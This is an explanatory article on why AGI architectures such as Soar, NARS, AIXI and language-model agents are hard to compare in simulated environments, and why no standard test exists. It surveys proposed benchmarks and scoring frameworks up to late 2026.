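# Comparing AGI architectures in simulated environments without a standard test

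## What is an AGI architecture, and what is being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks its builders did not foresee. An ordinary chess program or spam filter handles only one. Researchers use different criteria. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold for AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt when knowledge and computing resources are insufficient, with no human-level threshold.

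Researchers have proposed dozens of AGI architectures over several decades. An *architecture* is the fixed plan of a system's parts, their connections, and the kinds of knowledge they can hold. An *agent* is a running system built to that plan, with its own parameters, acquired knowledge, sensors and actions.

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) uses a car assembly line to show the difference between an architecture and the agents that share it. The line fixes the order of work, so nobody can fit the wheels before the axle is in place, but it leaves open how each station does its job. On the same line, a worker may tighten the wheel bolts one after another, or a robot may tighten them all at once. Two factories that follow one plan can produce cars of very different quality, and two agents that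 share an architecture can differ just as much.

What counts as part of the plan is partly a matter of convention. De los Riscos and colleagues exclude algorithms, while Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, includes an architecture's memories, data representations, processes and interfaces, as long as they do not depend on the task. In Laird's account, learning adds content to this structure but cannot change the modules or their connections. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguish a system's constants from everything that changes with experience, but they concede that the distinction can be blurry. It is least clear for systems that rewrite their own code.

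### The designs

Soar and ACT-R are *cognitive architectures*, designs modelled on or inspired by the human mind. In both, working memory holds the current situation, stored rules match against it, and the system carries out one internal action per cycle. ACT-R is mainly used to model human behaviour, so it restricts working memory to a fixed set of small buffers, and each cycle represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Soar, which is mainly meant to support general AI agents, puts no limit on working memory. When its rules don't determine which action to take, it creates a subproblem to work out the answer and can store the result as a new rule.

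Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) on the assumption that a reasoner never has enough knowledge or computing power but must still work in real time and accept new tasks at any moment. Every belief therefore carries a record of its evidence. If *w* is the total number of relevant observations and *w*⁺ the number that supported the belief, its frequency is *w*⁺/*w* and its confidence is *w*/(*w*+1). A rule that held in 3 of 4 cases has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If it held in 75 of 100 cases, its frequency would still be 0.75, but its confidence would be 0.99. Hammer and Lofthouse's *OpenNARS for Applications* describes the implementation ONA, which learns rules such as "after event *a*, operation *op* leads to *b*" and tries actions at random until it has such rules.

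AERA, the Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture, comes from Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. According to the project's site, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, an AERA agent starts from a small "seed" of hand-written code. It then learns many small models of cause and effect from experience, and uses them to predict events and plan towards its goals.

AIXI is a mathematical definition that no computer can run. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Hutter argues that this is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. He compares a reduced version, AIXI*tl*, only with agents limited to computing time *t* and program length *l*, and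 it needs computing time of the order of *t*·2^*l*. For programs only 100 bits long, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰.

Ordinary reinforcement learners improve by trial and error from a numerical reward. Q-learning estimates the total reward that will follow each available action in each situation (the action's Q-value), and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In actor-critic methods, an actor picks actions and a critic predicts the reward, and both are corrected using the difference between the prediction and the outcome. A table of Q-values is a convenient baseline for serious AGI candidates, though few people consider it one itself.

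The newest design is a language model inside a *scaffold*. The model is a large neural network trained to predict text and then trained further. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that turns it into an agent by supplying memory, tools and a control loop. Fan and Lan (2026) observe in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that this software increasingly defines what such an agent is.

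It is easy to compare the wrong part of a language model with another architecture. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's network design together with its training algorithm. Anyone comparing a trained model with AIXI must first give AIXI the same training data.

### Where the designs stand in late 2026

Language-model agents are the strongest existing general systems. In 2026 they found nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and drafted patches. They also moved Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. No system built on Soar, ACT-R, NARS or AERA has a comparable record. Genewein and colleagues, who list both achievements, still find today's models clearly weak at learning continually after training,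 working over very long contexts, and planning robustly.

Research on the older designs continues. The AGI Society (2026) scheduled its 19th annual conference for July 2026 and listed AGI architectures and evaluation among the topics in its call for papers. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) reworks the theory of goals in the logic behind NARS, and OpenAERA describes AERA as still under development. Some work now applies language models to the older designs. For example, *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) is about using language models to translate models written for those two cognitive architectures.

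Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with about fifty modern systems, mechanism by mechanism. They concluded that modern agents have substantial parts of the older repertoire, such as adaptive memory and recovery from failure, often through reinvention rather than borrowing. They found no modern system that reproduces all of Soar's method for handling failure, in which a specific kind of deadlock opens an isolated subproblem and the solution becomes a permanent rule. These judgements rest on the two authors' own classification, without an independent check. They cover only which mechanisms are present, and Fan and Lan leave it to experiments to determine whether adding a missing mechanism would improve a modern agent.

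### Putting an agent to the test

An experiment places an agent in a *task-environment*, which Bieger and colleagues define as an environment paired with a task. The environment consists of objects and the rules they obey. The task is a set of criteria for which states of those objects are desirable and which count as success or failure. For example, a maze is an environment, and pairing it with the task "reach the exit" gives a different task-environment than pairing it with "visit every room".

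A *simulator* is software that runs task-environments and connects agents to them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A simulator becomes a benchmark only when somebody fixes the tasks and the scoring rule, and many simulators leave both open by design.

The *interface* between agent and environment is the form in which observations reach the agent and actions leave it. In Hutter's formal version, the agent issues an action *y*ₖ in cycle *k* and the environment returns an input *x*ₖ, which consists of an observation *o*ₖ and a reward *r*ₖ. This format suits a reinforcement learner but not ONA, which works towards explicit goals and receives events written in a formal language called Narsese. For visual input, Hammer and Lofthouse propose a program that tracks objects in the image and an encoder that turns the results into Narsese statements. A language model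 may need the scene as a paragraph of text. The same maze therefore has to be presented differently to each of the three agents, and a person has to write the translation into each form.

Such choices can shape the result. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark of reasoning problems. ONA runs each problem for 20 cycles and returns a frequency, which the researchers convert into one of three labels using fixed thresholds. They count no answer as "uncertain". They kept a problem only if ONA's label matched the known correct one. This filter is sensible for checking translations from English into Narsese, but it would make the benchmark useless for ranking ONA against another reasoner, because ONA gets every problem in it right by construction.

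Evaluators also choose between *black-box* evaluation, which considers only a system's inputs, outputs and the consequences, and *white-box* evaluation, which also examines internals such as the knowledge the agent gathered or how each module performed. Bieger and colleagues consider black-box testing the usual choice for fair comparison between very different systems, such as humans and machines, and white-box testing more informative for finding faults or judging whether a system understands its task. For example, white-box testing could show that two agents with the same score in a maze learned different things. One may have learned the layout, and the other a sequence of turns that happens to work.

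### Three questions in one

Someone who calls one architecture better than another may mean that the design is better in principle, that an agent built on it performs better now, or that the complete product is more useful. People easily confuse these meanings, partly because they evaluate systems for different reasons. Bieger and colleagues note that a developer wants to know what to improve, a user what the system can do, and a teacher how far training has come.

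Wang uses a simple notation to separate a system's design from its present performance. Let *S*(*t*) be the system's score on some set of problems at time *t*, and *S*′(*t*) the rate at which that score changes with experience. A conventional program that never learns may have a very high *S*, but its *S*′ is zero. People start from roughly similar places, so a single test score is some evidence of a person's ability to learn. Because computer systems have no such common starting point, a high score alone doesn't show how a system achieved it. Training can also raise a NARS agent's score on a problem without any change to NARS. Wang concludes that *S*′ measures intelligence, which is mainly a property of the design, while *S* measures skill.

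However, Bieger and colleagues observe that what a system already knows affects how fast it learns the next thing, just as knowing the letters helps a child learn to read. A steep learning curve may therefore reflect a good design or useful prior knowledge, and it takes further experiments to tell which.

The answer to even the narrower question of which agent performs better now may depend on the task. *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer) compares ONA with Q-learning in the video games Space Invaders and Pong and in a grid world with a simulated robot. The two did about equally well on reactive tasks with the Markov property, meaning that the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. ONA did better on tasks that lacked this property.

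The three questions can have different winners. Suppose the candidates are a large neural network trained for one benchmark, a commercial language-model agent, and AIXI. On the broadest possible range of tasks, AIXI wins in principle. Genewein and colleagues note that, given the same training data, it must eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as the range widens. The specialised network may well score higher on its one benchmark. An office that wants its invoices sorted needs the language-model agent, because it can open the files, follow instructions in plain English and ask when an amount looks wrong.

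The lead of language-model agents is strong evidence about which agents perform best today and which products are worth having. It is weaker evidence about which designs are better, because those agents have had far more data, computing power and money than any other kind, and nobody has tested Soar or NARS with resources on that scale.

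## Why is there no standard test for AGI architectures?

The people who work on Soar, NARS and language models have never agreed on a test, and they would still need one even if all the systems had the same data and computing power. They mean different things by intelligence, their systems can't easily take the same test, and they have a stake in which test the field adopts. Even if they agreed on a test, it would lose much of its value once developers had seen it.

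### What to measure

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* sorts definitions of AI into five kinds, by what a computer should have in common with a human mind. Each kind suggests its own way of measuring AI.

| Kind of definition | What the computer should share with a person | Measure that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Perceptions, internal states and actions | Likeness to the brain |
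| Behaviour | Perceptions and actions | The Turing test: can judges tell its conversation from a person's? |
| Capability | Solutions to particular hard problems | Performance on those problems |
| Function | Abilities such as reasoning, learning and planning | A checklist of abilities |
| Principle | The general rule *F* that turns a whole history of perceptions *P* into actions *A*, so that *A* = *F*(*P*) | How well the system follows the rule |

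The same machine can do well on one measure and badly on another. A chess program that searches millions of positions but never learns does well on a measure based on solving hard problems, but gets no credit under Wang's own definition, which is of the "principle" kind.

People who agree on the kind of definition can still disagree about the test. Legg and Hutter also look for a general principle, and define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They consider limits on computing resources unnecessary in the definition, or even wrong. Wang replies that hardly anyone calls it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best. Wang's test would therefore need a time limit, which would distort the results of theirs.

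Wang concludes that no common benchmark is meaningful for systems built on very different definitions of intelligence. Even similar definitions don't guarantee a common test. François Chollet, who created the ARC set of abstract puzzles, defines intelligence much as Wang does, as efficiency in acquiring new skills. But Wang considers ARC unsuitable for NARS because the puzzles are entirely visual.

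But disagreement about definitions can't fully explain the lack of a standard test. Psychologists have argued about IQ for decades, and people still use IQ tests. Wang also concedes that every camp, except perhaps the brain modellers, ends up judging systems by the tasks they accomplish. A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role in the definition, which would match how we talk about intelligent animals and human experts.

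Researchers who compare architectures on shared tasks still have to choose the tasks. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) collects several proposed tests, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, earning a university degree, or doing many of the jobs that people do. An agent without a body could do much paid office work and still fail the coffee test.

### Systems that cannot take the same test

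A score depends on the agent, the task and the environment, so an experimenter can attribute a difference in scores to the agent only by holding the task and environment constant. This seems to require giving every system the same test. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) follows this reasoning and concludes that such a test is "clearly an impossibility", because it would have to work for all AI systems and also reveal a difference between any two that someone wants to compare.

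They assert this without proof, and their second condition is stricter than necessary, since a school exam is useful even when many pupils tie. The first condition is the real obstacle, as a dispute over CommAI, an environment for developing general learners, shows. CommAI's designers suggested that an object detector could convert images into a more language-like form before they reached the agent. *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence* (2017) objects that much recent progress in machine learning came from systems that adapt their own representations to the final goal, which a separate detector prevents. But ONA relies on such a detector for visual input, so a format that lets ONA take part handicaps a neural network.

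Differences in how systems learn cause a similar problem. Thórisson and colleagues define a task as a problem assigned to an agent, and they count how it is assigned as part of the task. A planning program receives a description of the goal at the start, while a reinforcement learner may get only occasional rewards. By this definition, the two have different tasks even in the same maze.

An evaluator also cannot assume that a system will pursue the test's goal. Bieger and colleagues imagine a child alone in a room with a multiple-choice IQ test. The child may answer the questions, ignore them, or tick boxes to make a pretty pattern, so an evaluator could learn little about the child's ability from a low score. Evaluators can offer incentives or try to infer the system's goal from its behaviour, but to make that inference they usually have to assume that the system is reasonably competent,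 which is part of what the test was meant to establish.

### A stake in the outcome

Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, gave a more awkward explanation in his 2010 paper *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*. He wrote that researchers sometimes recommend tests on which they expect to excel, and that they tend to underestimate the tools they know least and overestimate those they helped to create. Rohrer offers this as an insider's admission and has no data on how common it is.

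Research groups' preferences among tests matter because nobody can impose a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World* explains that a dataset becomes a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts it as a shared way to compare methods. A group that expects to do badly on a test can decline to use it. Yet rivals in other parts of AI have accepted common contests, including the RoboCup robot soccer tournaments and the driverless-vehicle races run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had concrete goals that nobody disputed. Self-interest is probably a bigger obstacle to a standard test in AGI, where a group can always defend its favourite test by appealing to its own definition of intelligence.

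### Rohrer's seven criteria

Rohrer proposed seven criteria for a good AGI benchmark. Success should mean solving the right problem (*fitness*) and require broad problem-solving ability (*breadth*). The result should be a quantity, not just a pass or fail (*specificity*). The test should be cheap to run (*low cost*) and easy to explain to someone with a high-school education (*simplicity*). It should give meaningful results for primitive systems as well as for those beyond human level (*range*), and it should reward performance on a task regardless of the system's method (*task focus*).

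Each requirement is reasonable, but they are hard to satisfy together. Breadth conflicts most obviously with low cost, because every new kind of task needs its own materials, trials and scoring. A test covering every computable environment would be as broad as possible, but nobody could run it. Rohrer considers an incomputable benchmark to have no practical value, however good it is in other respects.

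A standard test also needs problems at many levels of difficulty, because problems that separate two beginners are too easy to separate two experts. This adds to the work of building the test.

Breadth also makes a single number harder to interpret. Suppose agent A scores 9 for navigation and 2 for conversation, while agent B scores 4 and 6. A wins by 11 to 10 if the scores are simply added, but B wins by 16 to 13 if conversation counts double. Rohrer would allow a list of scores instead of a single number and suggests ranking agents with a standard distance formula, but any such formula weights the scores. Choosing the weights means deciding what matters in intelligence, which researchers already disagree about.

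Making a measure simpler can make it less fit for its purpose. Rohrer gives the example of a company that measures its concern for employees by the number of reported injuries. This measure is easy to explain, but the company can get a perfect result by having nobody work. Rohrer warns similarly about tests of risk and reward, on which rats occasionally outperform people. A machine with the intelligence of a rat could therefore score higher on such a test than one with the intelligence of a human.

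Judging architectures by their performance on tasks also favours some researchers' goals over others, because it excludes likeness to the brain, the measure that brain modellers care about most. Rohrer accepts this on the grounds that biological plausibility is too loosely defined to settle arguments.

Rohrer's proposals show how difficult it is to compromise between breadth and feasibility. Rohrer (2011), in *Accelerating progress in Artificial General Intelligence*, outlines a "direction task", in which a human coach directs a machine through a novel task in an unfamiliar environment. The direction task is extremely broad, but Rohrer admits that it may be idealistic. The alternative is an "AGI battery", a collection of more specific tasks within reach of systems at the time. Both had to be defined in more detail before anyone could run them.

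### The 2009 roadmap workshop

In October 2009, a group of researchers met at the University of Tennessee to work out a shared route to human-level AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) describe the result in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They considered the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the technical and theoretical problems. There were nearly as many architectures as researchers. Almost every project that gave its agent a real or virtual body did so in a way that was incompatible with the others and usually couldn't be repeated by other researchers. Some RoboCup leagues were an exception, since every team had to use the same robot and could change only its software, but Adams and colleagues judged soccer too narrow for AGI.

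The group didn't try to settle the definition of intelligence. It adopted a practical goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson: a system that can learn to do any of the thousands of jobs people do. It then took over, with small changes, a list of eight characteristics that John Laird and Robert Wray had drawn up together with their requirements for architectures:

1. The environment is complex, with diverse, interacting and richly structured objects.
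2. The environment is dynamic and open, so the agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events.
3. Regularities that matter for the task exist at several time scales.
4. Other agents affect performance.
5. Tasks can be complex, diverse and novel.
6. Interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex and limited.
7. The agent's computing resources are limited.
8. The agent exists over a long period and operates continually.

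The list is meant to exclude narrow systems from the start. Chess, for example, has an opponent, but its pieces and rules never change, so it isn't open. Including the seventh item also means taking a side in the dispute between Wang and Hutter, because it excludes an agent with unlimited computing power.

Adams and colleagues then combined tasks and environments into what they call scenarios. They say there are seven scenarios but describe only six. Their map of the field also includes Nilsson's goal of human-level AGI.

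- *General video-game learning.* The agent gets the picture, the sound and the controls, with no access to the game's code. It must learn many games, including some that its developers didn't know about in advance.
- *Preschool learning.* A robot or virtual agent plays with blocks and balls, talks with people and acts out roles.
- *Reading comprehension.* The agent works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the children's assessments. It begins with picture books and eventually has to judge an author's purpose.
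- *Story or scene comprehension.* The agent turns a story into another form, such as a film sequence, or describes a film in words.
- *School learning.* The agent joins a real high-school class through an avatar on a screen. It receives symbolic descriptions of the room, so it needs no sight or hearing.
- *The Wozniak test.* A robot knocks at the door of an unfamiliar home, finds the kitchen and makes coffee. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. The name comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that any robot would ever manage this.

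To accommodate different designs, the school scenario uses hidden human staff to turn speech and gestures into symbols when software can't. This lets a logic-based system attend class before anyone has solved perception for it, but also removes the part of the problem where a neural network might have an advantage.

The group also refused to put the skills in order. Deep-learning and robotics researchers usually start with perception and movement, while those who prefer logic start with language and inference, so any fixed order would favour one side. For the same reason, Adams and colleagues did not propose a competition. Its organisers would have to decide which tasks come first or count most, so the contest would appeal to some schools much more than others.

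They recognised that a long list of tasks encourages what they call the "big switch statement", in which a developer writes a separate program for each task and a switch that selects the right one. To discourage this, they recommended a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks, in an environment that nobody has fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. They also listed 14 areas of competence and suggested that good performance in half of them, across several scenarios, would be very substantial progress. But they call their list intuitive, and splitting one area into two would change the percentage of areas in which an agent performs well without any change in the agent.

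In one of their sample tasks, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves the room, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and the agent must say where Sam thinks the ball is. Psychologists have long used puzzles like this to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) criticises AI researchers who test this ability with such puzzles alone, and recommends deriving the tasks from a full account of the ability. Adams and colleagues offered the puzzle only as an illustration. The workshop produced a map but not a benchmark, because they left the full set of tasks and the scoring to later work.

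### The trap of developers' experience

Even if researchers agreed on all of this, Xu and Ren (2022) argue in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* that a fixed test would still fail because of what they call the trap of developers' experience. An AGI agent should be able to solve problems that neither it nor its developers have met before. Suppose an agent gets stuck in the dead ends of a new kind of maze. Its developers study the recording, realise that following the left-hand wall leads to the exit, and add a rule that makes the agent do this. The agent gets out on the next run and its score rises, but the developers solved the maze, and the rule may be useless for anything else.

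Keeping a test problem secret only delays the point at which developers tailor their systems to it. They need to see the problem after the first test, because a test does little to advance research if developers cannot learn from it what mistakes their agent made. That knowledge will influence the next version, even if they have no wish to cheat. A method made for the problem can then outperform a general system, so the test rewards specialization when it was supposed to measure generality.

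The history of AI supports the argument. Early researchers chose chess and theorem proving because these seemed to require intelligence, but their techniques did not carry over well to other fields. Adams and colleagues give the example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but would have needed substantial reprogramming to work on other problems.

ARC is a newer case. Its designer meant it to measure the ability to learn new skills, but *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that entrants in the ARC competitions aimed for the highest score on the test set. They tuned their systems' built-in knowledge to the puzzles and generated artificial training data in the same style. Some probed the test set by submitting hundreds of attempts.

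Despite the trap, developers who fix a fault in one maze may have found a fault that affects many tasks, and they can check by trying the new version on unrelated problems. The argument is therefore stronger against a fixed set of problems than against testing in general. Xu and Ren acknowledge that evaluators could keep inventing new problems, but they prefer to generate artificial worlds whose laws differ from ours and from one another, so that what developers learn in one won't necessarily help in the next.

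### Several benchmarks or a theory of tasks

Rohrer recommends choosing several benchmarks that are useful to many researchers instead of waiting for one that everybody accepts. People never agreed on how to measure human intelligence, so full agreement on machines may be too ambitious. Wang is much more doubtful about common benchmarks but also recommends relying on many tests, each contributing some evidence. If a system is more intelligent than *p* per cent of the systems compared with it, *p* can serve as its IQ until the comparison group changes.

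Bieger and colleagues call it futile to look for a single test "or even a standard battery of tests", because researchers do not agree on what features adaptive systems should have or what they are for. Thórisson and colleagues add that a battery would become obsolete as systems evolve, and that systems specialized for it would beat it. This criticism applies less to a set of benchmarks that researchers keep replacing, as Rohrer's approach allows. Even then, if one agent wins in a maze and another at reading, nobody can tell what the difference means without knowing how the two tasks are related.

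Both papers, which share some authors, therefore call for a *task theory*, a general account of how tasks differ. Their model is aeronautics, where an engineer who simulates a new aeroplane can change the wind speed or the angle of descent and know from physics what the change means. AI researchers have no such knowledge when they replace one game with another. A task theory should let them compare tasks, describe them more or less abstractly, break them into parts, estimate the time and energy they need, measure their complexity, and construct new variants. Researchers could then test each system in its "natural habitat" and still compare the results.

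In a small example from Thórisson and colleagues, an agent must drive a vehicle of mass 2 over a frictionless surface from position 2 to position 10. It starts with 10 units of energy, can observe only its position, and controls only its power, from 0 to 10. At full power it uses up its energy in one second, coasts the rest of the way and arrives after 2.863 seconds. At a steady power of 0.15 it takes 9.865 seconds and has 8.52 units of energy left. An experimenter can use these figures to judge how hard a variant is before any agent has tried it. With a deadline of 20 seconds, low power is enough, but with a deadline of three seconds the agent must accelerate hard from the start. Hills, wind or a noisy sensor would each make the task harder in a way the experimenter can specify.

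They suggest a more general measure, which is the number of successful action sequences divided by the number of all possible sequences. This gives the chance that an agent acting at random will succeed. If that chance is 1 in 10 for one task and 1 in 20 for another, the chance of doing both in succession is 1 in 200. Direct counting works only for very small tasks, so larger tasks have to be built from smaller ones or broken down into them.

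It is doubtful that such a measure would work as intended. A random guesser has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of opening a four-digit lock whether the code is 0000 or 7316, but a person who tries the obvious codes first will find 0000 much sooner. Bieger and colleagues themselves observe that difficulty arises from the interaction between a task and an agent. Comparing one agent's result in a maze with another's in reading therefore requires knowledge of the agents as well as the tasks. Thórisson and colleagues accept that a full evaluation would also need theories of learning and of agents. In 2016 they wrote that even the task theory did not exist yet and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece. Rohrer's imperfect benchmarks can be used without a task theory, so his was the only one of the two answers that researchers could act on immediately.

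## Have recent AGI tests supplied the missing standard?

Researchers proposed several broad tests of AGI in 2025 and 2026, but the field has not adopted any of them as its standard. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. With no agreed test to apply, the society compared the model's abilities with a range of proposed tests and frameworks.

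Two of the main proposals from these years draw on psychology and measure machines against people. A third tests whether a system that starts with no knowledge can learn to predict a stream of bits.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over about a century by giving people many different mental tests and analysing which results rise and fall together. The theory groups narrow skills, such as repeating a list of digits, into broad abilities, and nearly all the major IQ tests now follow it.

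Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of an "AGI score". They then graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
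| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
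| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Unlike most benchmarks, this one has no fixed set of questions and no program that marks the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. They consider this more reliable than a fixed dataset, which a system can master without learning the underlying skill. They also advise evaluators to rephrase questions, since companies sometimes train models on material very close to a test. A drawback is that two careful graders may give the same system different totals.

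The framework is most useful for showing where a model is weak. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Users can mask the memory gap by pasting whole documents into the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, but this becomes expensive and stops working when a job runs for weeks. Adam Khoja, who helped write the framework, argues in Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, that ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except this one, which needs a breakthrough. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

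Little data is available for tracking progress towards that figure. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI had released newer models.

### What an average hides

A total lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% for speed and zero for memory storage still earns nine points for the two abilities combined. Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain any new information should be called generally intelligent.

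Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, that other weights would be reasonable, and that evaluators should publish the whole profile along with the total. The remaining dispute is whether a better formula could make a single total adequate.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes one based on the generalized mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ it is

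*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how far a strong ability can offset a weak one. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. With *p* = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

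Suppose agent A scores 50 for reasoning and 50 for memory, while agent B scores 90 and 10. Both have an ordinary average of 50. A also scores 50 under the geometric and harmonic means, but B drops to √(90 × 10) = 30 under the geometric mean and 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18 under the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of the exponent *p* from −1 to 1, which gives A 50 and B about 31.5.

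Applied to the scores of the two OpenAI models, this method gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, a point above the published total.)

GPT-5's combined score of 24% depends heavily on what replaces a score of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores were, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the combined score to about 36%. Nobody can grade a model's memory finely enough to tell one millionth from one hundredth, so the exact value of 24% means very little.

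Fourati argues for strictness on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. As evidence, Fourati notes that the new scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on the second version of the ARC puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on a set of difficult language problems. But these are only two comparisons, and there is no reason why a composite that includes hearing and reaction speed should equal a score on abstract puzzles. Both formulas also rank the two models in the same order. The stricter mean exposes a crippling weakness more clearly, but a reader who has the ten separate scores can already see it.

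### Measuring machines against a human sample

The framework that Google DeepMind released in March 2026 produces a profile. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

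They propose to evaluate a system in three stages:

1. Test it on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should audit both tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
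3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

Unlike a score of 7 out of 10 for reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, a position at the 70th percentile of the human sample shows how many adults would do worse. The protocol also requires evaluators to report how uncertain each estimate is, partly because the same model can produce very different results when it repeats a task.

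Even so, percentiles are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of the people in it would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all of them. A system could therefore miss this threshold and still be as versatile as most adults.

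DeepMind does not appear to have published a completed profile of any real system by early December 2026. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and many of the necessary tests did not exist when it came out. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, to create tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

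One winner of the competition, the blogger zxsimon, describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* Turn Bench, a set of simple games that won the track for executive functions. In one game, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm to supply them later. Halfway through, the goal changes. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, decided that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building.

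This failure reveals a lack of flexibility, but Turn Bench still falls far short of DeepMind's protocol. Its human baseline came from five people, who found the games trivial. zxsimon also doubts that one prompt can reveal a model's full ability and acknowledges having no evidence that skill in these games carries over to real work.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes DeepMind's next public test, a set of 544 prompts released on Kaggle in November. The test checks whether models answer simple questions correctly every time, rather than measuring the faculties.

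### Learning from raw signals

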